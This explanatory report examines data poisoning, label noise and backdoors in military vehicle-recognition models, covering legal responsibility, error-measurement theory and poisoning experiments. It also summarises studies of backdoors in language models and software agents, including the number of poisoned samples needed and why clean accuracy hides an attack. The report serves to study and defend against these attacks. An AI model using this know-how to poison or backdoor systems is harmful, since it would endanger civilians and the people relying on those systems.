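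Wolf argues that a force using a recognition system could establish its false-positive rate as a precaution, and that other precautions depend on knowing this rate. An extremely high rate that human operators don't correct may make attacks indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful. Below that level, Wolf considers a further precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose retraining on checked labels would bring the share of cars misidentified as tanks back down from 5 to 2 percent, but would take the system out of service for two weeks. A commander weighing this needs both rates and estimates of how many cars the system will process and how many errors the analysts will catch. Bobenrieth, summarising a panel discussion of AI in cyber operations, similarly reports that states which automate their forecasts of civilian harm must be confident in the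 underlying information and protect it against poisoned training data.

Whoever corrupts the data also has to consider civilians. Conti accepts that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and warns that an adversary might blame the United States for civilian deaths. He would direct poisoning at models that identify military vehicles and away from those that support civilian infrastructure. But a model that detects military vehicles must also classify the civilian cars around them, so poisoning it can still affect civilians.

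Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that responsibility depends largely on what harm the manipulating party could reasonably foresee. In one hypothetical, a party poisons an opponent's system to make it more likely to engage, but the opponent won't use the system until the following month, at a time and place it chooses. The harm is arguably too abstract for the poisoner to foresee, so Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack than a backdoor, whose trigger lets the manipulator control when the errors occur. If the operation isn't an attack, the poisoner doesn't have to assess proportionality but still has a duty of constant care. The force using the system keeps its own duties in either case.

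Experts disagree about how far responsibility should shift from a system's user to whoever manipulated it. The Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of specialists, leaves the attacker's duties with the user if the manipulator merely foresees that the system will strike indiscriminately. Kwik would transfer them to the manipulator, because users often can't detect the manipulation in time. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, finds it hard to equate corrupting an opponent's decisions with controlling its weapons, and worries that treating them as equivalent could relieve the deceived side of its duty to take precautions.

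White notes in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that most data poisoning happens in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict rarely applies, and that harm during a later war doesn't bring the original act under that law. He still describes the risks of poisoning data behind medical systems or targeting support as "neither speculative nor remote", which is hard to reconcile with Kwik's view that the harm is often too abstract to foresee. Measurement could narrow this disagreement. If a state's own tests show that a certain corruption raises the share of cars named as tanks from 2 to 5 percent, it can foresee that kind of error even without knowing where the opponent will use the model. It can foresee much less if it knows only that overall accuracy will fall. Declining to run the test wouldn't necessarily protect the state, because Kwik's standard is what the party could reasonably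 foresee.

Better numbers alone can't determine whether an attack is lawful. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models can displace the judgement of context that proportionality requires. If a forecast is that three hundred more cars will be labelled as tanks, a commander has to consider separately how many of those labels could lead to a strike.

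### A claim that a test could contradict

With the invented results from the five pairs of runs, a usable claim would read:

> Five classifiers of one design were trained on 20,000 vehicle images, 800 of which showed civilian cars labelled as tanks. Five more were trained identically, but with those labels corrected. All ten were tested on 2,000 civilian cars in daylight drone images of one region. The classifiers trained with the wrong labels identified an average of 5 percent of the cars as tanks, compared with 2 percent for those trained with the corrected labels. The first rate is 3 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 5.3), or 2.5 times the second.

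It is much longer than Conti's sentence, but another team could repeat the work and get a result that contradicts it. A claim of this kind must contain:

- the true class and the wrong class, here civilian car and tank
- the kind of corruption, with the number of corrupted examples and the total, which here give a corruption share of 4 percent
- the model's design and training procedure, with enough detail elsewhere in the report for someone to repeat them
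- the test population, the number of objects tested, and any decision threshold (here each image simply gets the class with the highest score)
- the baseline rate from clean models on the same objects, and for a backdoor also the rates with and without the trigger for both kinds of model
- the change in percentage points and, unless the baseline is zero, as a factor
- the number of training runs, and an interval that reflects the differences between them
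- whether the claim concerns an average over such models or one particular deployed model
- any judgement that nobody measured, such as whether an opponent used the data, in a separate sentence with a numerical range for words like "likely"

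## How much accuracy is lost when training labels are wrong?

In the last example, all 800 wrong labels marked cars as tanks. Experiments on wrong training labels, known as label noise, often spread the errors across more classes. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other classes. Under asymmetric noise, wrong labels mainly name one or a few classes, usually similar to the correct one, as when annotators label T-62 tanks as T-72s. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

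A model can learn well despite many wrong labels if the errors are spread evenly across classes and the training set is large. But military training sets are often small, and their annotators are more likely to confuse similar vehicles than to make errors at random.

### Why scattered errors can cancel out

Suppose a set of blurred images all look alike, and 55 percent show a tank, 30 percent a military truck and 15 percent a civilian car. The best answer for any of them is "tank". If annotators then mislabel some of the images, choosing evenly between the two wrong classes, some tanks lose the "tank" label, but some trucks and cars gain it.

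| Noise rate | Labelled tank | Labelled truck | Labelled car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 30% | 45.25% | 31.5% | 23.25% |
| 60% | 35.5% | 33% | 31.5% |

"Tank" is still the most common label when most labels are wrong, although its lead has shrunk from 25 points to 2.5.

The general rule takes a few lines. Let K be the number of classes, n the noise rate, and p_k the probability that an image truly shows class k. An image can get the label k in two ways. Either the object is a k and the annotator is right, which has probability (1 − n) × p_k, or the object is something else and the annotator happens to choose k, which has probability (1 − p_k) × n/(K − 1). Adding the two gives:

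P(labelled k) = n/(K − 1) + p_k × (1 − nK/(K − 1))

The first term and the final bracket are the same for every class, so the class with the highest p_k also receives the most labels as long as the bracket is positive. The bracket reaches zero when n = (K − 1)/K, which is two thirds for three classes and 90 percent for ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, certain neural networks approach the lowest possible error rate as the training data grow without bound, even with no attempt to correct the labels.

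The limit is lower when errors are concentrated between two classes. If annotators label a share n of T-62s as T-72s and the same share of T-72s as T-62s, the gap between the two labels' probabilities is (1 − 2n) times the true gap. The gap is zero when n is one half, because each tank is then as likely to have the other's label as its own.

Labelling errors in one direction can reduce accuracy even when they affect fewer than half the images in a class. If annotators label 30 percent of civilian cars as tanks but make no mistakes on tanks, an image with a 29 percent chance of showing a tank will be labelled "tank" about half the time. A model that has learned these labels perfectly will therefore classify any image with more than a 29 percent chance of showing a tank as a tank. An older result for two classes, which Priebe and colleagues restate, implies that the model's error rate in this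 case can be up to 2.5 times the lowest possible rate. More data with the same fault won't reduce it. The extra errors all come from ambiguous images, since an unmistakable car is still labelled "car" 70 percent of the time.

### Why networks fall short of the limit

With finite data, errors don't cancel out exactly. If a training set has only three images of a truck seen from behind, two may have the same wrong label by chance. Networks can also memorise individual images together with their wrong labels (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026, *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*). A network that has memorised one car as a tank may also label similar-looking cars as tanks.

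*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that networks can nevertheless learn when the noise rate is close to the limit. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, the researchers added 100 images with random labels, and their network still classified over 90 percent of test digits correctly. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels given to images of a particular digit, on average 11 were correct and 10 named each of the nine other digits. The noise rate was therefore 89 percent, just under the 90 percent limit. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten random labels for each reliable one, accuracy was about 85 percent.

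Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of reliable labels fixed while they added noise. In a real dataset, an annotator's mistake replaces a correct label with a wrong one, and they found that losing correct labels did more harm than adding wrong ones. To classify 90 percent of digits correctly, their network needed about 2,000 reliable labels when each was accompanied by ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. So the paper's claim that deep learning is robust to massive label noise holds for very large datasets with scattered errors, but it gives little reassurance about a dataset of a few thousand radar images.

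They also tested noise that favoured particular wrong classes, and the network still performed well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one. They assumed throughout that a random process, not an opponent, produced the errors.

### Wrong labels in radar images of vehicles

In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested label noise on MSTAR, which has its own weaknesses as a test. The ten classes include two tanks, several armoured carriers, a howitzer, a truck and a bulldozer. The training set had 2,747 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and the test set had 2,425 taken at 15 degrees. They changed a set share of the training labels, either to any other class or to one similar class, and trained several kinds of model on the altered data.

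The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training, in which the network simply learns to reproduce the labels it is given.

| Noise rate | Accuracy, symmetric noise | Accuracy, asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.4% | 94.5% |
| 30% | not tested | 84.8% |
| 40% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| 50% | not tested | 71.5% |
| 60% | 54.9% | not tested |
| 80% | 29.1% | not tested |

In theory, a network can still learn to classify well at 80 percent symmetric noise, given enough data. Of the 299 training images of T-62s, about 60 would keep the right label, and each of the nine wrong classes would get about 27. The correct label is more than twice as common as any wrong one, but the network classified only 29.1 percent of the test images correctly. In Rolnick and colleagues' terms, the whole training set is equivalent to about 305 reliable labels and eight times as many random ones. Their digit network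 needed roughly 2,000 reliable labels at a similar ratio, and digits are probably easier to tell apart than armoured vehicles in radar images.

The comparison starts at 20 percent noise and includes no network trained on correct labels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost at 20 percent. If the same network would have scored 99 percent with correct labels, symmetric noise at that rate lowered its accuracy by about 13 points and asymmetric noise by about 4.5. If it would have scored 95 percent, the losses were about 9 points and half a point. A noise-resistant method called UNICON reached 99.1 percent at 20 percent symmetric noise, so the images are not inherently too hard to classify, but a different method's score can't serve as the baseline for ordinary training. The figures also don't show whether there is a safe level of noise below 20 percent.

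Accuracy fell faster at higher noise levels. It fell by 8.5 points when symmetric noise rose from 20 to 40 percent, and by 25.8 points when noise rose from 60 to 80 percent. The table lists one accuracy for each setting and no spread between training runs, so a gap as small as the one between 77.9 and 76.9 may be due to chance.

The high score at 20 percent asymmetric noise is surprising, since concentrated errors should do more harm than scattered ones. One possible explanation is that the asymmetric noise left some classes untouched. If half the labels in every class had been changed to one similar class, correct and wrong labels would have been equally common, and the network should have scored about 50 percent, but it scored 71.5. Fu and colleagues describe the swaps only briefly, with T-62 and T-72 as their example. If the swaps did leave some classes untouched, the share of wrong labels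 in the whole training set was lower than the stated noise rate.

A harder test used models trained on four classes with 30 percent symmetric noise. The test images showed two of those vehicles in versions that were missing from the training set. The full confusion matrix was published for this test, so the misidentification rates can be calculated. The model trained in the ordinary way classified 58.2 percent of the images correctly. It labelled 25 percent of the 2,712 images of T-72 tanks as the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, 12 percent as the BRDM-2, a scout car, and 6 percent as the BTR-70, a troop carrier. Its errors were spread unevenly over the classes, even though the wrong training labels were spread evenly. Some of the errors must be due to the unfamiliar versions, but again there is no model trained on correct labels to show how many.

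### Training that resists wrong labels

Many training methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels without anyone checking them by hand. Fu and colleagues propose one that builds on an earlier method, DivideMix. Both use networks' tendency to learn correctly labelled images sooner than wrongly labelled ones. Early in training, a wrongly labelled image therefore tends to have a high loss, meaning a large gap between the network's answer and the label.

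1. Two networks train on all the labels for five passes through the data.
2. For each class, the procedure collects the losses of all images with that label and fits two overlapping bell curves to them, one for low losses and one for high. It then calculates the probability that each image belongs to the low-loss curve.
3. If that probability is at least 0.6, the image keeps its label. Otherwise the procedure removes the label and keeps the image.
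4. Each network's sorting decides what the other network learns from, which makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes.
5. For each image without a label, the procedure averages both networks' answers on slightly altered copies and uses the result as a new label. It adjusts these guesses so that they don't pile up in a few classes.
6. The networks train on the kept and the guessed labels together, and the sorting starts again.

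DivideMix fits one pair of curves to all classes at once and doesn't adjust the guesses in this way. Fu and colleagues also give their networks a description of the 40 points on the vehicle that reflect radar most strongly.

At 40 percent symmetric noise, their method scored 98.1 percent, DivideMix 94.0 percent and ordinary training 77.9 percent. At 40 percent asymmetric noise, their method scored 90.7 percent, while DivideMix did no better than ordinary training (76.7 and 76.9 percent). A version of their method without the radar reflection points still scored 86.5 percent on asymmetric noise, so most of the improvement over DivideMix there came from the changes to sorting and relabelling.

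These gains are large, but other noise-resistant methods often did worse than ordinary training. Fu and colleagues compared eight published ones using only the images. At 20 percent asymmetric noise, seven of the eight scored below ordinary training. DivideMix, one of the seven, scored 86.8 percent, while ordinary training scored 94.5. In a test with four vehicle types, where the radar pointed down at 17 degrees in training and 30 degrees in testing, six of the eight scored below ordinary training at 40 percent symmetric noise. DivideMix scored 72.7 percent and ordinary training 88.2. At 60 and 80 percent noise in the same test, all eight beat ordinary training.

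The sorting step probably explains much of this. A T-62 labelled "T-72" looks plausible, so its loss may be low enough that the procedure keeps the wrong label. A correctly labelled vehicle seen from an unusual angle may have a high loss, so the procedure discards a good label. When few labels are wrong, the harm from losing good labels can outweigh the benefit of removing bad ones.

Kröber and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three methods of filtering out wrong labels on overhead images of landscapes and land use, with noise rates from 10 to 70 percent. Asymmetric noise spread over several classes was about as easy to filter as symmetric noise. Noise concentrated in a few confusions was harder to filter, and at high rates the filters no longer reduced the share of wrong labels. They attribute this to the ratio between a class's correct labels and its most common wrong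 label, the same lead that matters in the derivation above. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that methods for dividing remote sensing images into regions also tend to get worse under severe or highly structured noise.

A noise-resistant method's performance on one dataset is also a poor guide to its performance on another. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) reports that UNICON, which was competitive on other datasets, did unexpectedly badly on CIFAR-10, and attributes this to settings that need tuning for each dataset. A developer therefore needs some trusted labels to find out whether such a method helps.

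The kinds of errors a model makes may change even when its overall accuracy hardly does. In the test on unfamiliar vehicle versions, DivideMix raised accuracy from 58.2 to 59.2 percent. The share of T-72s labelled as BMP-2s fell from 25 to 14 percent, but the share labelled as BRDM-2 scout cars rose from 12 to 21 percent. Fu and colleagues' method reached 81.6 percent accuracy and cut the two shares to 10 and 4 percent respectively.

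All of these experiments used artificial noise. Symmetric and asymmetric noise both treat every image of a class alike, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out, whereas people mislabel a blurred vehicle more often than a clear one. According to *Handling Label Noise*, real errors tend to involve borderline images, which makes them harder to find but less harmful to accuracy. The same number of honest mistakes may therefore reduce accuracy on MSTAR by less than the artificial noise did.

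### Missing, shifted and misnamed boxes

A detector's training labels can be wrong in more ways than a classifier's. An annotator may overlook an object, draw a box around empty ground, put the box in the wrong place or choose the wrong class.

Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, introduced different kinds of errors into the boxes marking small drones in infrared training video, then trained a widely used detector on the result. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than half. Some kinds of error lowered the detector's confidence scores and others raised them, so the team tested each detector at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and then at the threshold that produced 2.4 false alarms per minute, the rate of the detector trained on the original boxes.

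| Training boxes | Hit rate at threshold 0.5 | False alarms per minute at 0.5 | Hit rate at 2.4 false alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 2.4 | 97.5% |
| 25% missing, scattered frames | 94.1% | 0.3 | 97.2% |
| 25% missing, consecutive frames | 83.2% | 1.0 | 90.8% |
| 50% missing, consecutive frames | 34.7% | 0.9 | 56.0% |
| Extra boxes in 25% of frames | 97.8% | 9.7 | 94.1% |
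| Boxes shifted, typically by 10% of object size | 29.9% | 1.1 | 87.8% |

Scattered gaps in the labels did almost no harm, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and most of them still had boxes. When the gaps came in long runs, some views of the drone were never labelled. A military annotator who consistently overlooks vehicles under trees would create this second kind of gap.

The result for shifted boxes depends heavily on the threshold. If a unit switched to a detector trained on shifted boxes and left the threshold at 0.5, its hit rate would fall to 29.9 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover most of the lost hits, with the same false alarm rate as the old detector. The loss that remains at 0.3 shows how much of its ability to recognise drones the detector has lost.

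The drone detector had only one class, so that experiment couldn't include wrong class labels. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, tested wrong class labels and misplaced boxes on everyday photographs with 20 classes. Their detector had a mean average precision of 78.2 percent when trained on clean labels. This fell to 69.3 percent when 40 percent of the class labels were wrong, to 59.3 percent when the edges of every box moved by up to 40 percent of its width or height, and to 50.0 percent with both kinds of error. A procedure that corrected boxes and class labels during training raised the last figure to 69.1 percent.

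The two percentages measure different things, so misplaced boxes may not be the worse fault they appear to be here. At "40 percent" noise, six in ten names are still correct, but every box is wrong. The misplaced boxes overlapped the true ones by only 45 percent on average, less than detectors usually need for a match.

*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared all four faults on aerial images where the average object is under 13 pixels across. Missing labels and extra labels each lowered mean average precision by less than 2 points, even at a rate of 60 percent. Moving the boxes by up to 30 percent nearly halved the score, since a shift of a few pixels can put much of a tiny object outside its box. The small effect of missing labels is consistent with the drone results, because Zhu and colleagues removed labels at random and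 not in runs.

In one study, giving 40 percent of training objects the wrong class label moderately reduced a detector's mean average precision, from 15.8 to 13.7 percent. The score for vehicles, a common class, barely moved, from 24.5 to 24.2, but the score for swimming pools, a rare one, fell from 4.7 to zero. A military dataset with thousands of trucks and a few dozen missile launchers would have a similar imbalance. The study can't show how often a detector would mistake a car for a tank, because it puts all vehicles in a single class.

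Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) found less damage from a more moderate mixture of faults in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*. They corrupted 20 percent of the labels, split equally among missing, extra, shifted and misnamed boxes. On street scenes, one detector's score fell from 52.1 to 50.3 percent and a larger one's from 56.8 to 52.9. The larger detector may have lost more because it had more capacity to memorise the errors.

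In ordinary public datasets, wrong class names are the rarest of these faults. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, which contains street scenes, they found 57 missing boxes, 18 misplaced boxes and fewer than 3 wrong class names for every 100 original labels. In COCO, which contains everyday photographs, the figures were 44, 21 and fewer than 1. Many of the missing objects were small.

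Military data may have a larger share of wrong names, because far fewer people can tell a T-62 from a T-72 in a radar image than can tell a car from a pedestrian. Boxes can also be misplaced when a drone carries both an ordinary and an infrared camera, because the two images may not line up and boxes drawn on one are then in the wrong place on the other. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) points out that this makes every box on the second image wrong, whereas most noise-resistant methods for detectors assume that many boxes are reliable.

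## What changes when the errors are chosen by an attacker?

An attacker can choose which training examples are wrong, whereas honest labelling mistakes fall wherever the images are confusing or the annotators are tired. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this difference to separate poisoning from noise. It defines noise as a random process that determines which examples go wrong, and poisoning as an attack in which the attacker picks a limited number of examples to change.

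Suppose a training set has 10,000 vehicle images, 1,000 of which show flatbed trucks, and 500 of the labels (5 percent) are wrong. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, about 50 of the flatbeds are mislabeled. If an attacker puts all 500 on flatbeds, half the flatbeds are labeled "military" and half "civilian", and the labels alone don't show which is right.

Diochnos also considers an attacker who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples. With two classes, a learning algorithm needs no more data to cope with this attacker than with random mistakes at the same rate, and it can tolerate any rate below one half. Attackers who choose which examples to corrupt, or who alter the images as well as the labels, are more dangerous.

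### Three aims

An attacker may want to lower a model's overall accuracy, cause errors on one class or object, or plant a backdoor. These attacks have very different effects on the results of an ordinary test.

An attack that lowers overall accuracy is the easiest kind to notice, because any test with correct labels will show the drop. Scattering wrong labels through the training data is also an inefficient way to cause one. In Fu and colleagues' radar experiments, ordinary training still reached 86 percent accuracy when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

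An attack on one class is harder to notice, since a model can get much worse on that class while its overall accuracy barely changes, as the earlier confusion-matrix example showed. An attack on a single object, such as one particular ship, may leave accuracy unchanged because the test set probably doesn't include that ship.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) groups attacks on particular inputs with backdoors because in both cases the model still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. An attacker aims for more with a backdoor, which should work on any input that carries the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, gives the example of a road-sign classifier that reads any stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign.

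| Aim | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Test that would show the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | Falls | Any test with correct labels |
| Errors on one class | Falls by at most that class's share of the images | A misidentification rate for that class |
| Errors on one object | Usually unchanged | A test that includes the object |
| Backdoor | Usually unchanged | A test that includes the trigger |

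*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the attacker must also have some access to the inputs the finished model receives, because a backdoor works only when its trigger is present. An armed force that wants its own tanks overlooked has some of that access because it controls the tanks.

### The error that no learner can rule out

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a limit on how well any learner can resist an attacker. The learner must sort objects into two classes, such as military and civilian, and receives training examples one at a time. Each example has probability b, the corruption share, of coming from the attacker, who can choose any image and any label. Otherwise, the example is honest. For almost any problem of this kind, no learner can guarantee that its final rule will misclassify a share of ordinary objects smaller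 than b/(1 − b), however much data or computing power it has.

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof, which flatbed trucks can illustrate again:

1. Two rival rules agree about every vehicle except flatbeds. Under one rule flatbeds are military, and under the other they are civilian. One rule is true, and the learner doesn't know which.
2. Let e be the share of flatbeds among all vehicles. The learner receives an honest flatbed, with the right label, with probability (1 − b) × e.
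3. Whenever the attacker can supply an example, it is a flatbed with the wrong label. The learner receives one of these with probability b.
4. If (1 − b) × e = b, flatbeds arrive equally often with each label. The training data then look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more of them doesn't help.
5. The learner has to choose one of the rules. If it chooses the false one, it misclassifies every flatbed, and its error is e. Solving the equation in step 4 gives e = b/(1 − b).

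When b is 5 percent, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent. Of 10,000 training examples, 9,500 are honest, including 500 that show flatbeds with the right label, and the attacker's 500 show flatbeds with the wrong label. Kearns and Li's rule of thumb is that 90 percent accuracy requires less than about 10 percent corruption.

In the proof, the model would misidentify every flatbed and get every other vehicle right, for an overall error of 5.3 percent. A model with a low overall error can therefore still misidentify every vehicle of one kind.

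The limit describes a worst case, so it does not predict what 5 percent corruption would do to a real model. The proof assumes that some kind of vehicle makes up exactly the share of traffic the attack needs, that the attacker knows this, and that the learner has no other information about that vehicle. Twenty flatbed images checked by an expert could give a developer that information. Most corruption would therefore do less harm than the proof allows. But a poor training method could do worse than 5.3 percent, because the limit applies to the best possible learner.

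Small changes in the assumptions change the limit considerably. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a learner can halve the original limit if its rule may answer at random. A rule that tosses a coin for each flatbed gets about half of them right, whichever rival rule is true. An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt roughly doubles the limit for fixed rules. In the opening example, such an attacker mislabels 500 of 1,000 flatbeds, and a learner that guesses wrong misclassifies 10 percent of all vehicles.

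| What the attacker controls, at a 5% corruption share | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Image and label of examples that chance selects | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Image and label of examples the attacker selects | 10% | 7.5% |
| Only the label of examples the attacker selects | 10% | 5% |

The right-hand column may be the more relevant one for images, even though nobody would want a targeting system to decide at random. Blanc notes that the higher limits depend on a single input that recurs many times in the data. If no input is that common, a fixed rule can achieve nearly the same error as a random one. Image data may meet that condition, since two photographs of flatbeds are rarely identical.

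All these limits concern the average error on ordinary objects. They don't restrict backdoors in the same way, because ordinary data contain few or no objects with the trigger. A model can misclassify every object with the trigger without any noticeable rise in its average error, so an attacker may need to corrupt a far smaller share of the training data.

### Does the share or the number matter?

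If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is corrupted, developers can dilute the corrupted examples by collecting more clean data. This won't work if success depends on the number of corrupted examples. Larger datasets are then easier targets because they give the attacker more places to insert the same number.

The best evidence that the number of corrupted documents matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a network's adjustable weights). They tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 corrupted documents, but not with 100.

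Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text but was no better protected. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of corrupted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one of their experiments, however, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

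In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) likewise found, across 161 training runs of a software agent, that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and near that threshold the outcome depended on the random seed.

Neither 250 nor 750 is a usable estimate of the threshold for a model that recognises vehicles. The two figures differ by a factor of three even between language models with different tasks. Souly and colleagues' documents also averaged about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), and a language model learns from predicting every token. An image classifier has only one label per image, though it usually trains on the whole collection many times. Producing gibberish is also a different behaviour from labelling a tank as a car.

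Military datasets are also much smaller. The MSTAR training set that Fu and colleagues used has 2,747 images, so an attacker who needed to corrupt 250 images would be corrupting 9 percent of the set, and 750 would be 27 percent.

For image classifiers, the evidence on the number and share of poisoned examples is less clear. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* held the share at 1 percent while varying the size of the training set and found no consistent trend, which suggests that neither the share nor the number alone determines the outcome.

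The percentage of training data that is corrupted can also mislead readers if it is unclear whether it refers to one class or the whole training set. The backdoor attacks tested in *SAGE* (2026) corrupted 10 percent of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 1 percent of the whole training set.

The problem is worse when some classes are rare. *RPP* (2026) reports that attacks on extremely unbalanced data succeeded more than 95 percent of the time with 0.3 percent of the data corrupted. For example, if a military dataset has 20,000 images and 60 show a new missile launcher, 0.3 percent of the dataset is 60 images, as many as the launcher has. A claim about corruption in such a dataset should give the number of corrupted examples in each class as well as the overall share.

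### Why ordinary accuracy barely changes

Seddik and Seddik's *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a backdoor hardly affects ordinary accuracy. Its model is a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The neuron learns to separate two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution of examples. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples of one class and relabels them as the other.

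Seddik and Seddik prove that accuracy on clean data does not change to first order in the corruption share, which means that any change shrinks at least as fast as the square of the share. If a 1 percent share lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, a 0.1 percent share would lower it by about 0.002 points, or one extra error in 50,000 test images. If the loss were proportional to the share, it would be 0.02 points.

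The corrupted examples shift the boundary between the classes, so the model makes more errors on one class and fewer on the other. To first order, these changes cancel, so the average of the two error rates stays the same.

The separate misidentification rates can therefore change even when accuracy does not. If the classes were tanks and cars, the model might misidentify slightly more tanks as cars and slightly fewer cars as tanks. These shifts would also be small at a small corruption share, and a model with many classes may not follow this pattern. Still, this is another reason to report errors in each direction separately.

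Their other main result concerns audits that estimate how many examples an attacker would have to corrupt and how strong the trigger would have to be. Some estimates assume a linear model, or one whose internal features stay fixed during training. In such a model, an attacker who corrupts a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same success rate. An auditor might conclude that a backdoor based on very few examples would need a conspicuous trigger.

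Modern networks learn new features as they train, and one of these can respond to the trigger itself. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the same hundredfold reduction in the corruption share then requires a trigger only about three times as strong. Audits based on linear models therefore underestimate the risk, and the underestimate grows as the corruption share falls.

The exact factors depend on an idealised model in which the neuron has already found the most useful feature for detecting the trigger, although Seddik and Seddik also checked that ordinary training gets fairly close to it. They compared the two kinds of learning in networks trained on artificial data and on three public sets of small images, including CIFAR-10. At every corruption share, a weaker trigger worked on the networks that developed their own features. This supports the direction of the result, but these images are much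 simpler than radar or drone imagery, so the factor of three shouldn't be used to rate a military model.

### One attack on six network designs

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) tests one attack method on several network designs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.

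| Network design | Clean accuracy, no corruption | Clean accuracy, 1% share | Attack success, 0.1% share | Attack success, 0.2% share | Attack success, 0.4% share | Attack success, 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 1.5% | 72.3% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| ResNet34 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 94.3% | 53.6% | 87.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
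| DenseNet121 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| VGG19 | 92.5% | 92.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| WideResNet34 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 84.9% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

When 0.1 percent of the training images were poisoned (50 of 50,000), the attack's success rate ranged from 0.4 to 87 percent across the six designs. It failed against VGG19 but usually worked against DenseNet121, so testing one design would have been a poor guide to the others. At 1 percent, success exceeded 90 percent in all six. VGG19 went from almost no effect at 0.4 percent to almost complete success at 1 percent, so a safe result at one share is weak evidence that a larger share is also safe.

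Clean accuracy did not reveal the corruption. At a 1 percent share, it stayed within about half a percentage point of the uncorrupted model's, and in four of the six designs it was slightly higher. Picard found gaps of that size between CIFAR-10 models that differed only in their random seed.

Random seeds may also explain part of the spread in attack success. The table gives one figure for each combination, with no range over repeated runs. If image models resemble the software agents in *SilentCall*, where the seed decided the outcome near the threshold, attack success on a second ResNet18 trained at the same 0.1 percent share might be far above 1.5 percent. The results show that attack success can vary greatly at a small share, but they don't establish which designs are safer.

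The pattern at 1 percent doesn't hold for every dataset either. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the attack at a 1 percent share had a success rate of 0.4 percent against VGG19 and over 90 percent against the other five designs. Its success rate against VGG19 reached 99 percent only when the share rose to 3 percent. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, the attack at a 0.5 percent share succeeded on 0.2 percent of images against ResNet18 and on 85 to 96 percent against four other designs.

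These figures also show that, for image models, a threshold measured on one dataset can be badly wrong for another. Attacks on ResNet18 succeeded 72 percent of the time with 100 corrupted images on CIFAR-10, but almost never with roughly 6,400 on ImageNet. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number or share of corrupted images, because the datasets also differ in image size, number of classes and the permitted strength of the trigger.

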